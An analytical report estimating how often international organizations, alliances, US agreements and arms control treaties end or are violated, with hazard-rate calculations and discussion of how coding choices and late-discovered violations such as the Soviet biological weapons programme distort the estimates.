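The average rate is far less certain than the number of deaths suggests, because the deaths are clustered in time. If all 218 were independent, the 95% interval would extend only about 13% either side of the estimate. But the yearly rate in the 1940s was nearly seven times the rate in the 1980s, and there have been only a few major upheavals from which to estimate how often decades like the 1940s occur.

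If one decade in five resembles the 1940s and the rest resemble the 1980s, the long-run failure rate is about 1% a year, although no single decade has that rate. An organization has an 86% chance of surviving thirty years that include no decade like the 1940s, but a 64% chance if they include one. A forecast for a new agreement therefore depends heavily on the chance of a major upheaval during its life, and more data on failures in quiet years would do little to improve the forecast.

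### Why the average age at death misleads

The organizations that ended had lasted 23 years on average. Using that average alone would overstate the annual hazard rate, at 4.3% (1/23), because it leaves out the 343 organizations that still existed (the censored cases).

The 218 dead organizations contribute about 5,014 organization-years (218 × 23). Every survivor dates from 2005 or earlier, so each had lasted roughly ten years or more by 2015. If all of them had lasted exactly ten years, they would add 3,430 organization-years and lower the rate to 2.6% a year. Their average age was certainly higher. If we assume an average of 35 years, total exposure is 17,019 organization-years and the rate is 1.3% a year. An average of 25 years would give 1.6%, and 45 years would give 1.1%.

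The naive figure is therefore more than three times too high under the central assumption. The error grows with the share of cases that have not ended, so it is largest for young or durable agreements.

### Organizations that exist only in name

Even when few organizations die, some of the survivors may no longer do anything. Gray (2020), in *Life, Death, Inertia, Change*, argues that recording only whether an organization exists misses much of what happens to it, including long periods of inertia. Her earlier work on international economic organizations since 1950 found that about 52% were alive and functioning, 10% were essentially dead, and 38% were "zombies", which continued to operate without making progress on their mandates.

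If inactive "zombie" organizations counted as failures, there would be nearly five times as many failures. That would be too harsh in some cases, because an inactive organization can revive. The Arab Maghreb Union in North Africa stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed in 2012. Under a strict rule that treats ten years of inactivity as death, it would have counted as dead before it resumed. Still, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that most organizations that are inactive for that long stay inactive.

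States may stop meeting under a restraint agreement because they all comply and have nothing to discuss, or because none of them takes the limits seriously any more. Gray's categories do not transfer directly to these agreements, but they show how much the failure rate can depend on whether failure means legal termination or loss of function.

### What helps an organization survive

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, followed a sample of 150 organizations from 1815 to 2014. By 2014, 36 had died without a successor, new organizations had replaced 16, existing ones had absorbed nine, and 89 were still alive. Dividing by the 4,829 organization-years in their full-period model gives an annual rate of about 0.75% for death without a successor and 1.3% for all three kinds of ending. Both rates may be slightly too high because the model drops years with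 missing data.

The sample was random within each region and policy field, but the researchers made sure it included prominent organizations such as the United Nations and NATO. These all still existed, so including them slightly lowers the estimated rate. Median survival was about 65 years.

Staff size was the only design feature that clearly predicted an organisation's death. A secretariat of more than 50 people reduced the hazard rate by about 77% (95% interval roughly 20% to 93%). Only four large organisations in the sample died, and three of those deaths followed Germany's rearmament, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War.

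The coding probably exaggerates this effect. Debre and Dijkstra found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. If they found no sign of a large staff in their sources, they coded the organization as small. Some failed organizations may therefore count as small only because few records of them survive. Also, states may pay for large secretariats only in organizations they already value.

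The paper found no benefit from flexible treaty terms, such as withdrawal clauses and amendment procedures, but this is only weak evidence that such terms do not help. In the model that tests each clause separately, a withdrawal clause multiplies an organization's risk of death by 1.4, with an interval from about 0.5 to 3.9, so the true effect could be anything from halving the risk to more than tripling it. About three-quarters of the organizations had these clauses, which left few without them for comparison.

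Wars between members had no significant effect either. This does not necessarily contradict the waves of deaths around the world wars, because 36 deaths are too few to rule out a large effect, and a general war can also destroy an organization whose members are not fighting one another.

### Alliances

Military alliances have ended much faster. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) studied 304 two-party alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 and followed them to 2001. They left out pure non-aggression pacts, which promise peace but require no military cooperation.

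Of the 304 alliances, 105 ended in violation, which includes breach of a major provision and abrogation before the scheduled end. The partners renegotiated 75 to change the main obligations. Another 47 ran to their scheduled end, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence to an outside power. The remaining 44 are censored, either because they were still in force or because a new agreement continued the same obligations.

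The main model covers 3,878 alliance-years. Dividing all 260 endings by that total gives an ending rate of 6.7% a year, or a half-life of about ten years. The rate for violations alone is 2.7% a year. These rates are perhaps 5% too high in relative terms, because the counts include 15 alliances that are missing from the model.

Leeds and Savun estimated the risk of violation with a competing-risks model, which censors alliances that ended in any other way. This can hide violations that were about to happen, because a state that can credibly threaten to leave may get its partner to renegotiate, as the paper suggests. Some of the 75 renegotiations probably took the place of violations, so an alliance that could not be renegotiated might face a higher risk of violation than 2.7%.

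Their coding could also miss breaches that the partners tolerated. Kenya took no active part in Ethiopia's war with Somalia in 1977–78, despite a mutual defence pact. The two governments reaffirmed the pact afterwards, so it counts as unbroken.

In the model, the hazard rate of violation was about 2.5 times as high once either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10% since the alliance began. It was about 2.2 times as high in a year when a member formed an alliance with another state, though some states may have looked for a new partner because they already wanted to leave the old one. It was about 1.8 times as high with a change in a member's political institutions.

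Each democratic member reduced the hazard rate of violation by about 55%. The rate was 59% lower in alliances between a major and a minor power, and 62% lower where the agreement also covered non-military cooperation such as trade. The last result suggests that adding other benefits to a restraint agreement might make it more durable, although friendly states may just be more willing to sign broad agreements.

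Some findings about alliances may not apply to restraint agreements. An alliance was more likely to end early when the outside threat to a member fell, because it had lost part of its purpose. In an arms control treaty, the threat usually comes from the other parties, and less fear of them could make the limits easier to keep. Alliances that required peacetime military coordination were more likely to end in violation, and the hazard rate doubled with each step on a three-level scale. The researchers had expected the opposite and had no clear explanation.

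An alliance's lifespan, like an organization's, is a poor guide to its reliability. Alliances that ended in violation had lasted 8.8 years on average, compared with 7.9 years for those that states honoured until their scheduled end.

### American agreements

The United States can make a binding international agreement in two main ways. A treaty, in the narrow American sense, needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement usually rests on authority Congress has already given the president and does not need that consent. International law does not distinguish between the two.

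In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compared how long the two kinds last, using 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012. He counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the State Department's yearly list of agreements it considers in force. This method counts every kind of ending, including planned expiry and replacement, and can record an ending late. For example, the START I nuclear treaty expired in December 2009 but was still on the 2010 list.

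About 20% of the agreements, or roughly 1,590, had ended. All the agreements together provide 129,518 yearly observations, so the rate is about 1.2% a year. The agreements that ended had lasted an average of 7.3 years, and dividing 1 by that average would give a rate of almost 14% a year, which is 11 times too high. The error is much larger than for the organizations because the average leaves out the 80% of agreements that were still in force.

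For a typical agreement, which he defines as a defence agreement with Mexico from the Reagan years, Nyarko puts the probability of breakdown over the period at 0.15 for a treaty and 0.5 for an executive agreement. These figures are almost certainly cumulative hazards (H) rather than probabilities, because the formula 1 − exp(−H) converts them to 14% and 39%, which match the 0.14 and 0.4 he gives elsewhere in the paper. Spread over thirty years, the hazards imply an annual breakdown rate of about 0.5% for the treaty and 1.7% for the executive agreement.

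The gap persists after Nyarko adjusts for subject, partner country, president and the difficulty of winning Senate votes. It also remains when he drops the shortest-lived 10% of executive agreements, in case presidents had made those alone. But presidents choose which form to use. Only 5% of the agreements were treaties, and presidents may save the Senate process for commitments they already expect to last. Nyarko interprets the gap similarly, arguing that a president who makes the effort to win two-thirds of the Senate shows other states that the commitment is serious. If so, putting a fragile agreement through the Senate would not necessarily make it last.

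The alliance data are another reason for caution. Leeds and Savun found that alliances requiring ratification were no less likely to end in violation, though there was some evidence that states renegotiated them less often. Nyarko's data do not separate violation from renegotiation. Treaties may last longer mainly because they are harder to replace, rather than because states are less willing to break them.

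### The yearly rates compared

| Event | Number | Exposure in agreement-years | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any end of an organization (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni) | 218 | 17,019 (partly assumed) | 1.3% | 1.1–1.5% |
| End without successor or merger (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni) | 110 | 17,019 (partly assumed) | 0.65% | 0.5–0.8% |
| Any end of an organization (Debre and Dijkstra) | 61 | 4,829 | 1.3% | 1.0–1.6% |
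| End without successor or merger (Debre and Dijkstra) | 36 | 4,829 | 0.75% | 0.5–1.0% |
| Any end of an alliance (Leeds and Savun) | 260 | 3,878 | 6.7% | 5.9–7.6% |
| Violation of an alliance (Leeds and Savun) | 105 | 3,878 | 2.7% | 2.2–3.3% |
| Any end of a US agreement (Nyarko) | about 1,590 | 129,518 | 1.2% | 1.2–1.3% |
| End of a typical US treaty (Nyarko) | model estimate | – | 0.5% | – |
| End of a typical US executive agreement (Nyarko) | model estimate | – | 1.7% | – |

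As in the earlier table of exits, the intervals are calculated as if events were independent, so they are too narrow. The two sets of figures for organizations agree well, but they are not independent evidence because both datasets draw on the same list of organizations.

The similar overall rates for organizations and American agreements are partly a coincidence. Most of the American agreements have only two parties and no secretariat, and many of their endings may have been routine. Alliances ended at about five times the rate of either group, and they were violated at a higher rate than organizations ended for any reason. If 1.3% of agreements ended each year, 68% would survive thirty years, compared with 13% at the alliances' rate of 6.7%.

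It is not clear how much of that gap comes from the nature of alliances. Many had fixed terms, and 47 ended when those terms expired. The periods also differ, since the alliance data cover both world wars, while Nyarko's thirty years include the end of the Cold War but no war between great powers.

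## How long arms control agreements have lasted

Arms control treaties are restraint agreements in the strict sense, unlike most of the alliances and organizations that scholars have counted, but there are far fewer of them. The existing lists contain between about 20 and 130 agreements. Most were compiled to compare how states design agreements or to study whether the agreements keep the peace. None includes a failure rate, so calculating one requires counting treaties one at a time.

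### What the datasets record

The largest list of arms control agreements is the Alva Myrdal Centre's database at Uppsala University, which *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes. It covers agreements since 1817, and the centre released it in 2024 and enlarged it in 2025. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, used the database to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties check compliance. Nearly 40% had no oversight. The others relied on consultation, states' own reports, or verification. States concluded 17 agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

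Tefera and colleagues call the agreements without oversight fragile, but they did not compare lifespans, and some well-known cases fit the opposite pattern. New START and the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, both had inspectors and have ended, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and is still in force. This pattern may only reflect that states insist on inspection where they have the most to fear from cheating.

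The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* includes a chart of cumulative withdrawals from arms control treaties. A cumulative total can only go up, and it will climb faster as states join more treaties, even if the risk of withdrawal per party-year stays the same.

Kreps's smaller dataset, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, has had more influence on research into how long agreements last. It lists all 48 arms control agreements that states have proposed since 1945, 29 of which took effect, with their dates of signature and entry into force. To calculate how long the agreements lasted, researchers have to add the dates on which they ended.

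The third list, from Lippert's *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (2025), covers Europe and leaves out purely nuclear agreements. It gives the status of 29 agreements between rivals since the First World War. Ten are in force, 16 are no longer valid, one has been replaced, one is suspended and one never took effect. Lippert counts the peace treaties after each world war as a single case because the victors imposed similar terms on all the losers.

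Lippert's table does not include end dates, but it allows a rough estimate of how often agreements end. By 2025 the ten surviving agreements had accumulated about 602 agreement-years, counting from the years he lists. If we assume that the 18 that ended or were suspended lasted 20 years on average, they add 360. Eighteen endings in 962 agreement-years is a rate of 1.9% a year, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 3.0%. An average of 10 years would make the rate 2.3%, and an average of 30 would make it 1.6%.

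Four very old agreements have a large effect on this figure. They cover the Svalbard archipelago, the Åland Islands, Greek islands in the Aegean and the passage of warships through the Turkish Straits, and account for 400 of the 962 agreement-years. Without them the rate is 3.2%. Analysts could easily leave them out by accident because, as Lippert observes, agreements that cause no disputes attract little discussion. A list of famous treaties may therefore contain too many failures, which is the opposite of survivorship bias.

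All four restrict what states may do in a particular place. Agreements that limit a country's whole arsenal have survived less often. In Lippert (2024), *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, nine of 22 cases include nationwide limits. According to the status table, only two of those nine are still in force, compared with seven of the other 13. This gap is only suggestive, because if nationwide limits made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in seven.

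The 2024 article also scores each agreement's success, based on its years in effect, whether states still carry it out, and whether the parties went to war and why. It rates 13 of the 22 agreements as successful, five as partly successful and four as failures. Success differs from survival, since four of the 13 successful agreements have ended, including the post-1945 peace terms. The article concludes that nationwide limits between rival great powers tend to fail. Lippert's thesis, which repeats the analysis with 19 cases, finds that great-power rivalry does not consistently lead to failure, so the pattern depends on a few cases.

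### How coding choices can hide or create failures

In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, a master's thesis at the University of Denver, Budlong (2021) added end dates to the 29 agreements from Kreps's list that took effect. To study which features go with a long life, she used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of yes-or-no conditions that accompany an outcome. The outcome was whether the agreement had lasted more than 24 years, and the conditions were a dispute-settlement body, verification provisions, at least one nuclear-armed member, and a mechanism for transferring technology.

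She found that long-lived agreements had a nuclear-armed member and no technology transfer. Her most surprising result was that agreements without verification also tended to last longer. Seventeen of the 29 agreements had no verification, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary arrangement among exporters that had lasted 46 years.

The 24-year cut-off undermines these results. All seven agreements in the "short" category began in 1997 or later, so none could have lasted more than 24 years by 2021. One is the Treaty of Bangkok, which bans nuclear weapons from Southeast Asia and took effect in 1997. The category therefore mostly reflects when an agreement began. Budlong acknowledges the problem and expects most of the seven to last more than 24 years eventually. She kept them because otherwise she would have no short agreements to compare.

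By her coding, none of these seven agreements had ended by 2021, so they are censored cases. On her dates, they had accumulated about 145 agreement-years by then with zero failures, which gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the annual failure rate. Treating "short" as "failed" would wrongly give seven failures and a rate of 4.8% a year.

The cut-off also affects the thesis's findings about agreement design. According to its case descriptions, three of the seven short agreements were among the 12 with verification and four were among the 17 without it, so the shares are nearly equal, at 25% and 24%. The result for nuclear-armed members has a similar weakness, because just six agreements lacked such a member and at least two of those were short only because they were recent.

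Budlong's other choice, to count a treaty as still in force if a later agreement replaced or absorbed it, lowers the rate. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, which froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers, had a term of five years. START I, which cut both sides' long-range nuclear forces, lasted fifteen. She put both in her long category. She classed SORT, a 2002 treaty on the same weapons, as a young agreement that may yet become long, although New START had replaced it ten years before she wrote.

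Even if a replacement is not a failure, SORT should contribute only its 7.7 years in force. Budlong's rule keeps adding failure-free years for SORT and its predecessors for as long as SORT's successor survives, so New START alone would cause four treaties to accumulate failure-free years at the same time.

Her thesis recommends that future research use a hazard model instead of a cut-off. This would solve the first problem, because hazard models handle censored cases properly, but not the second, because they also require correct end dates.

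### Six treaties between Washington and Moscow

Six treaties limiting nuclear missiles or defences against them have entered into force between the United States and the Soviet Union or, later, Russia. Most of the dates come from *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue by the Congressional Research Service for members of the US Congress.

| Treaty | Entry into force | End | Years | How it ended |
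|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 3 October 1972 | 3 October 1977 | 5.0 | Expiry |
| ABM Treaty | 3 October 1972 | 13 June 2002 | 29.7 | US withdrawal |
| INF Treaty | 1 June 1988 | 2 August 2019 | 31.2 | US withdrawal |
| START I | 5 December 1994 | 5 December 2009 | 15.0 | Expiry |
| SORT | 1 June 2003 | 5 February 2011 | 7.7 | Replacement by New START |
| New START | 5 February 2011 | 5 February 2026 | 15.0 | Expiry |

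The six agreements lasted a combined total of about 104 years. Six endings in that time give a hazard rate of 5.8% a year, or a half-life of 12 years. The 95% interval runs from 2.1% to 12.6% a year, which corresponds to half-lives from 33 years down to less than six. The estimate is close to the 6.7% rate for military alliances.

Small disputes over dates barely change the annual failure rate. In 1977 both governments agreed to keep observing SALT I until they completed its successor, which they signed in June 1979. Extending SALT I to that date lowers the rate to 5.7%. Masters and Baumgartner's timeline for the Council on Foreign Relations, *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, dates President Trump's announcement that he would leave the INF Treaty to August 2018, while the Congressional Research Service dates it to 20 October. The count uses the day the withdrawal took effect, so this difference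 does not affect it. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and ending the treaty there would raise the rate only to 6.0%.

The definition of failure matters much more. If only withdrawals count, the ABM and INF treaties are the only failures, and two failures in 104 agreement-years is a rate of 1.9% a year. A third definition counts endings that left no agreed limit in place. It excludes SALT I, because both sides kept observing it, and START I, because SORT was still in force when START I expired. It includes New START, which expired without a successor, although Masters and Baumgartner report that officials were discussing whether to keep to its limits. Together with the ABM and INF treaties, that makes three failures, or 2.9% a year.

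The count also changes if successive treaties are counted as one regime. From December 1994 to February 2026, at least one treaty always limited both sides' strategic weapons, first START I, then SORT alongside it, then New START. Merging those three leaves four agreements and four endings in 97 agreement-years, or 4.1% a year. Merging them also removes some double counting, because START I and SORT overlapped for more than six years and limited the same forces.

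A broader merger would treat all six as a single regime of nuclear restraint between two rivals, since at least one of them was always in force from October 1972 to February 2026. That regime ended once in 53 years, a rate of 1.9% a year. The interval (0.05% to 10.4%) is so wide that it is almost useless. The rate happens to match the one for withdrawals, but the two measure different things.

| What counts as a failure | Failures | Agreement-years | Rate per year | 95% interval |
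|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any ending of the six treaties | 6 | 104 | 5.8% | 2.1–12.6% |
| Ending with no agreed limit left in place | 3 | 104 | 2.9% | 0.6–8.5% |
| Withdrawal by either side | 2 | 104 | 1.9% | 0.2–7.0% |
| Any ending, with START I, SORT and New START as one | 4 | 97 | 4.1% | 1.1–10.6% |
| End of the whole series | 1 | 53 | 1.9% | 0.05–10.4% |
| Any ending, with two nuclear testing treaties added | 6 | 176 | 3.4% | 1.3–7.4% |

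All six treaties have ended, so a rate calculated from them alone may be too high. Two other treaties between the same states, from 1974 and 1976, limit the size of underground nuclear explosions. They took effect in December 1990, and the Congressional Research Service still lists the United States as a party. Adding their 72 agreement-years lowers the ending rate to 3.4% and the withdrawal rate to 1.1%. But these two treaties have had little to restrain since 1992, when the United States stopped testing altogether.

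The ending rate would fall to about 1.9% if we also counted the 1963 agreement on a hotline between the two capitals and the 1988 and 1989 agreements on advance notice of missile launches and major exercises. None of these agreements limits a weapon, however, so the lower rate would be weak evidence about agreements that do.

Applying Budlong's rule on replacements to the six treaties has an even larger effect: it lowers the estimated annual rate of endings by more than three-quarters. When she completed her thesis in November 2021, five of the six had ended in a total of 99 agreement-years, a rate of 5.0%. Her rule would have counted SALT I, START I and SORT as still in force, giving two endings in 166 agreement-years, or 1.2%.

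The two withdrawals amount to an exit rate of about 1% per party-year, roughly 30 times the average for unilateral exits from multilateral treaties in Schmidt's data. This rate is based on about 207 party-years, with each of the two states bound for about 104 years, and ignores the three other former Soviet republics that joined START I. The United States made both exits, so its rate was 1.9% and Russia's was zero. With so few events, this is weak evidence that one state is a less reliable partner than the other, particularly as the INF withdrawal followed an American accusation of Russian cheating.

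None of the six agreements has been in force since February 2026, so this group will provide no further agreement-years of evidence unless the two governments conclude another treaty.

### Six multilateral bans

The record looks different for treaties with many members. The Congressional Research Service lists as in force six of the best-known bans, which protect particular places or prohibit particular weapons.

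| Treaty | Entry into force | Years to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | June 1961 | 65.5 |
| Outer Space Treaty | October 1967 | 59.2 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1970 | 56.8 |
| Seabed Treaty | May 1972 | 54.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | March 1975 | 51.7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1997 | 29.6 |

With no endings in about 317 agreement-years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.95% on the annual failure rate. Even at that rate, a treaty would have a 75% chance of lasting thirty years, compared with 18% at the bilateral rate of 5.8% a year.

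The contrast is partly because larger treaties can survive a withdrawal, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did when North Korea left in 2003. Three of the six bilateral treaties also expired at the end of their terms, which a treaty of unlimited duration cannot do.

A fairer comparison counts, for both groups, only withdrawals by Washington or Moscow from treaties without an expiry date. The ABM and INF treaties had two such withdrawals in 61 agreement-years. The six bans had none in 317, although both states belong to all of them. If the annual risk were the same in both groups, there would be a 2.6% chance that both withdrawals were from the bilateral treaties. So the difference is probably real and does not come only from the number of members. It may come from what the treaties forbid, since a ban on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed restricts a state much less than a limit on its main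 missile forces.

The choice of bans also affects the estimate. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which took effect in 1992, capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft of NATO and the former Soviet bloc. Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, when the NATO countries suspended their own obligations. Counting 2023 as the treaty's end adds one failure and 31 agreement-years, which makes the rate for the seven treaties 0.29%, with an interval of 0.01% to 1.6%. Dating the failure to 2007 would halve the treaty's life but barely change the pooled rate.

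Adding more bans lowers the figure again. The same catalogue lists seven other multilateral weapons agreements in force, from the Geneva Protocol of 1925 against poison gas to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. They add about 267 agreement-years and no endings. Including the CFE Treaty, the total is one ending in 615 agreement-years, or 0.16% a year. But the catalogue describes its list as a selection, and treaties that fell out of use decades ago are less likely to appear in it.

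These rates count only legal endings, not violations such as the Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. States can also keep to a treaty while its wider benefits fade. *Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis on treaties from 1816 to 1987, found that treaties seemed to restrain military spending for about three years before the build-up resumed. Total spending is a loose measure of restraint, though, because a state can obey a limit on one weapon and buy more of another.

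### The interwar naval treaties

Four agreements made between the world wars provide an earlier test of both rates. They limited warships, then the most expensive weapons a great power could own. The Washington treaty bound Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy.

| Treaty | Entry into force | End | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | August 1923 | December 1936 | 13.4 | Japanese withdrawal |
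| First London Naval Treaty | October 1930 | December 1936 | 6.2 | Expiry |
| Anglo-German Naval Agreement | June 1935 | April 1939 | 3.9 | German withdrawal |
| Second London Naval Treaty | July 1937 | September 1939 | 2.1 | Outbreak of war |

Four endings in 25.5 agreement-years give a rate of 16% a year, with an interval of 4% to 40%, and a half-life of a little over four years. Lippert rates the two London treaties and the Anglo-German agreement as complete failures and the Washington treaty as a partial one.

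With a failure rate of 5.8% a year, we would expect about one and a half of these treaties to end in that time, and the chance of four or more ending would be 6%. At 0.95%, the upper bound for the modern bans, that chance would be less than one in 8,000. Three of the four treaties had more than two members, so having several parties does not guarantee a low failure rate. The naval treaties had more in common with the missile treaties than with the modern bans, since both capped weapons that their members already owned and were competing to build.

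That test assumes four independent failures, but the naval treaties all collapsed within three years as the same powers moved towards war. Counted as a single regime, they lasted from 1923 to 1939 and ended once, a rate of 6.2% a year with an interval of 0.2% to 35%. The chance of at least one ending in those 16 years is 60% at the rate for the missile treaties and 14% at the upper bound for the bans. The naval record still fits the higher rate better, but one collapse is not enough to rule out the lower one.

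## Violations, including those discovered years later

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for more than fifty years, and for the first seventeen the Soviet Union ran a secret programme to make the banned weapons. A treaty stays in force until its parties end it, whether or not they obey it. In her study of how long agreements last, Budlong treats long survival as a sign that states still find an agreement useful, not that they comply. A state that wants a forbidden weapon may prefer to keep the treaty in force, because leaving would alert its rivals and free them to respond.

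### Violations per state and per treaty

Counts of endings and exits miss such cases, so violations need their own rate. The numerator is the number of violations of a stated severity. The denominator is party-years, because individual states break treaties. It should arguably include only party-years for states able to commit the violation.

The best data are on the NPT. Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* counts a member as violating the treaty if it has a nuclear weapons programme. The data run from 1968, when the treaty opened for signature, to 2010, and exclude the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. Over 5,662 party-years, nine members had a programme at some point during their membership, a rate of 0.16% a year (95% interval 0.07% to 0.30%).

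Most of those party-years belong to states that could not have built a bomb or did not want to. If a quarter of them belonged to states with the necessary money, uranium and engineers (an assumption), the rate among those states would be 0.64% a year. Kaplow makes a related distinction between treaties that constrain their members and treaties that only screen them, by attracting states that would have complied anyway. For an agreement on a technology that few states can build, 0.64% is a better starting point than the lower rate for all parties.

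The same nine violations give a much higher rate when counted for the treaty as a whole rather than for each member, at about one every five years. This helps explain why Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a report for the National Institute for Public Policy, write that agreements never violated in the past century are "rare indeed", which seems to contradict Kaplow's low rate. If 180 members each had an independent 0.16% chance of starting a violation in a given year, there would be a 25% chance that at least one of them did. A large treaty that no member ever violated would therefore be surprising, even if almost every member complied almost all the time.

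Koch and colleagues studied four violations in depth: Germany's of the Versailles disarmament terms, the Soviet Union's of the ABM Treaty, Iraq's of the UN disarmament resolutions after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea's of its nuclear commitments. Koch later wrote in Trachtenberg (2026), *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology*, that only the Soviet case ended well. But the researchers chose cases in which nobody disputes the violation, and they concede that the sample may look skewed. Without a count of the states that complied, these four violations cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Two of the four also involved terms imposed on a defeated country, which the researchers consider more likely to be broken than terms a state accepts willingly.

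### Whether technical breaches should count

Kaplow leaves out what he calls technical noncompliance, such as failing to tell inspectors about a new facility in time. The NPT gives members 18 months to bring into force an agreement that opens their nuclear material to inspection. In 1995 only 55% of members had done so. Some of the rest had joined too recently to be late, but counting the others would raise the numerator from nine violators to dozens.

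One argument for leaving such breaches out of the count is that many have nothing to do with cheating. In *On compliance*, the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes argue that states often fail to meet obligations because they lack the capacity to do so, particularly when an agreement requires them to act rather than refrain from acting. The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their declared chemical weapons, but kept destroying them under inspection. Counting this as two failures of the Chemical Weapons Convention would treat delayed disarmament as if it were rearmament.

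The counterargument is that a technical breach may be the only visible part of a serious one. A declaration may be missing because a ministry is disorganized or because the state is hiding a laboratory. Before 1991, Iraq concealed a weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. For years, the inspection rules for states with very little nuclear material gave inspectors no way to check that a state's holdings were as small as it said. Kaplow notes that nobody has found a state using this loophole to hide a weapons programme, although the loophole would have made such a programme harder to find.

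The severity of a breach does not by itself determine whether an agreement survives. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, examined compliance disputes between Washington and Moscow under three nuclear treaties. It found that resolving them often depended more on politics than on technical matters, and above all on whether both sides still valued arms control.

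It makes sense to calculate separate rates for weapons programmes and technical breaches. An estimate of whether a ban will stop a weapon from being built should count only programmes to build it. Technical breaches are more useful as a warning sign, and they would far outnumber the few cases that matter most if both were counted together.

### What the US government found, 1984–2020

The longest public series of findings about one state's compliance comes from the American government, which began reporting to Congress on Soviet violations in 1984. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) reviews these reports up to 2020. Ford was then an Assistant Secretary of State, and his department has prepared the reports since 1999, when it took over the work of the arms control agency that wrote the early ones.

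The table covers ten treaties from Ford's review that took effect in 1972 or later. It dates each violation to when it began, as far as the evidence allows. The chemical weapons entry uses the date of the first finding because Ford gives no earlier date.

| Treaty | In force from | First Soviet or Russian violation | Years without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | 1983 | 11 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | 1975 | 0 |
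| INF Treaty | 1988 | mid-2000s | 17 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1990 | none found | 30 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1992 | 2007 | 15 |
| START I | 1994 | none found | 15 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 2003 | 6 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 2002 | 2004 | 2 |
| SORT | 2003 | none found | 8 |
| New START | 2011 | none found by 2020 | 9 |

Six first violations in 113 party-years give a rate of 5.3% a year (interval 2.0% to 11.6%), more than thirty times Kaplow's rate for the NPT. Part of the gap exists because the state concerned had both the means to break these treaties and a rival to gain on. The rest arises because the reports also include breaches that don't involve forbidden weapons. For example, Russia broke the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation flights over one another, by restricting some of the routes. If only forbidden weapons count,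 the biological, chemical and INF cases remain. Those three violations in about 161 party-years give a rate of 1.9% a year (interval 0.4% to 5.4%). The number of party-years is higher because the ABM, Open Skies and European conventional forces treaties now stay in the count for longer.

The figures depend on an assessor with an interest in the outcome. Ford's paper appeared weeks after Washington gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and defends that decision by citing Russian violations. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* objected that the State Department's 2020 report offered little evidence for its accusations, at a time when the administration was dismantling American arms control commitments. The early reports also covered only Soviet conduct, so they provide no comparable assessment of American compliance.

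At least one suspicion was wrong. Reports in the 1980s suggested that the Soviet Union was exceeding a size limit on underground nuclear tests. It and the United States had agreed to the limit but had not yet brought it into force. Joint experiments from 1987 onwards showed that the Soviet Union had not been cheating.

A government's interests can also lead it to report too few violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The State Department (2020) acknowledges that it makes some findings of violations only in the secret versions of its report. So the public record contains some false accusations and omits some real violations, and outsiders have no good way to tell which error is larger.

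### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union already had an offensive programme and continued it, so it was in breach from the first day. In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, and the United States concluded that it came from a Soviet weapons facility. In a 1984 compliance report, the United States declared the whole programme a violation. Moscow denied it until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that Russia had inherited. The breach had lasted nine years by the 1984 report and seventeen by Yeltsin's admission.

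Suppose an analyst in March 1985 had used the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention to estimate how often the Soviet Union broke its arms control treaties. If they counted only admitted violations, they would have found none in about 22 party-years, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 13% a year.

In fact, Moscow was violating both treaties by then. In 1983 the United States identified a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the ABM Treaty did not allow. The Soviet foreign minister later admitted it was "a clear violation". With hindsight, the record up to 1985 was two violations in about 11 party-years, or 19% a year, which is above the analyst's upper bound. Moscow is known to have broken both of these treaties, so 19% is not a general estimate of its reliability. But the error in the analyst's figure came entirely from the delay in learning about violations,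 so more careful statistics would not have removed it.

An analyst who believed the American accusations would have done better by counting both violations. But if they had dated the violations to the 1984 report, they would have estimated a rate of 10%, about half the true figure, because they would have counted years of cheating as years of compliance.

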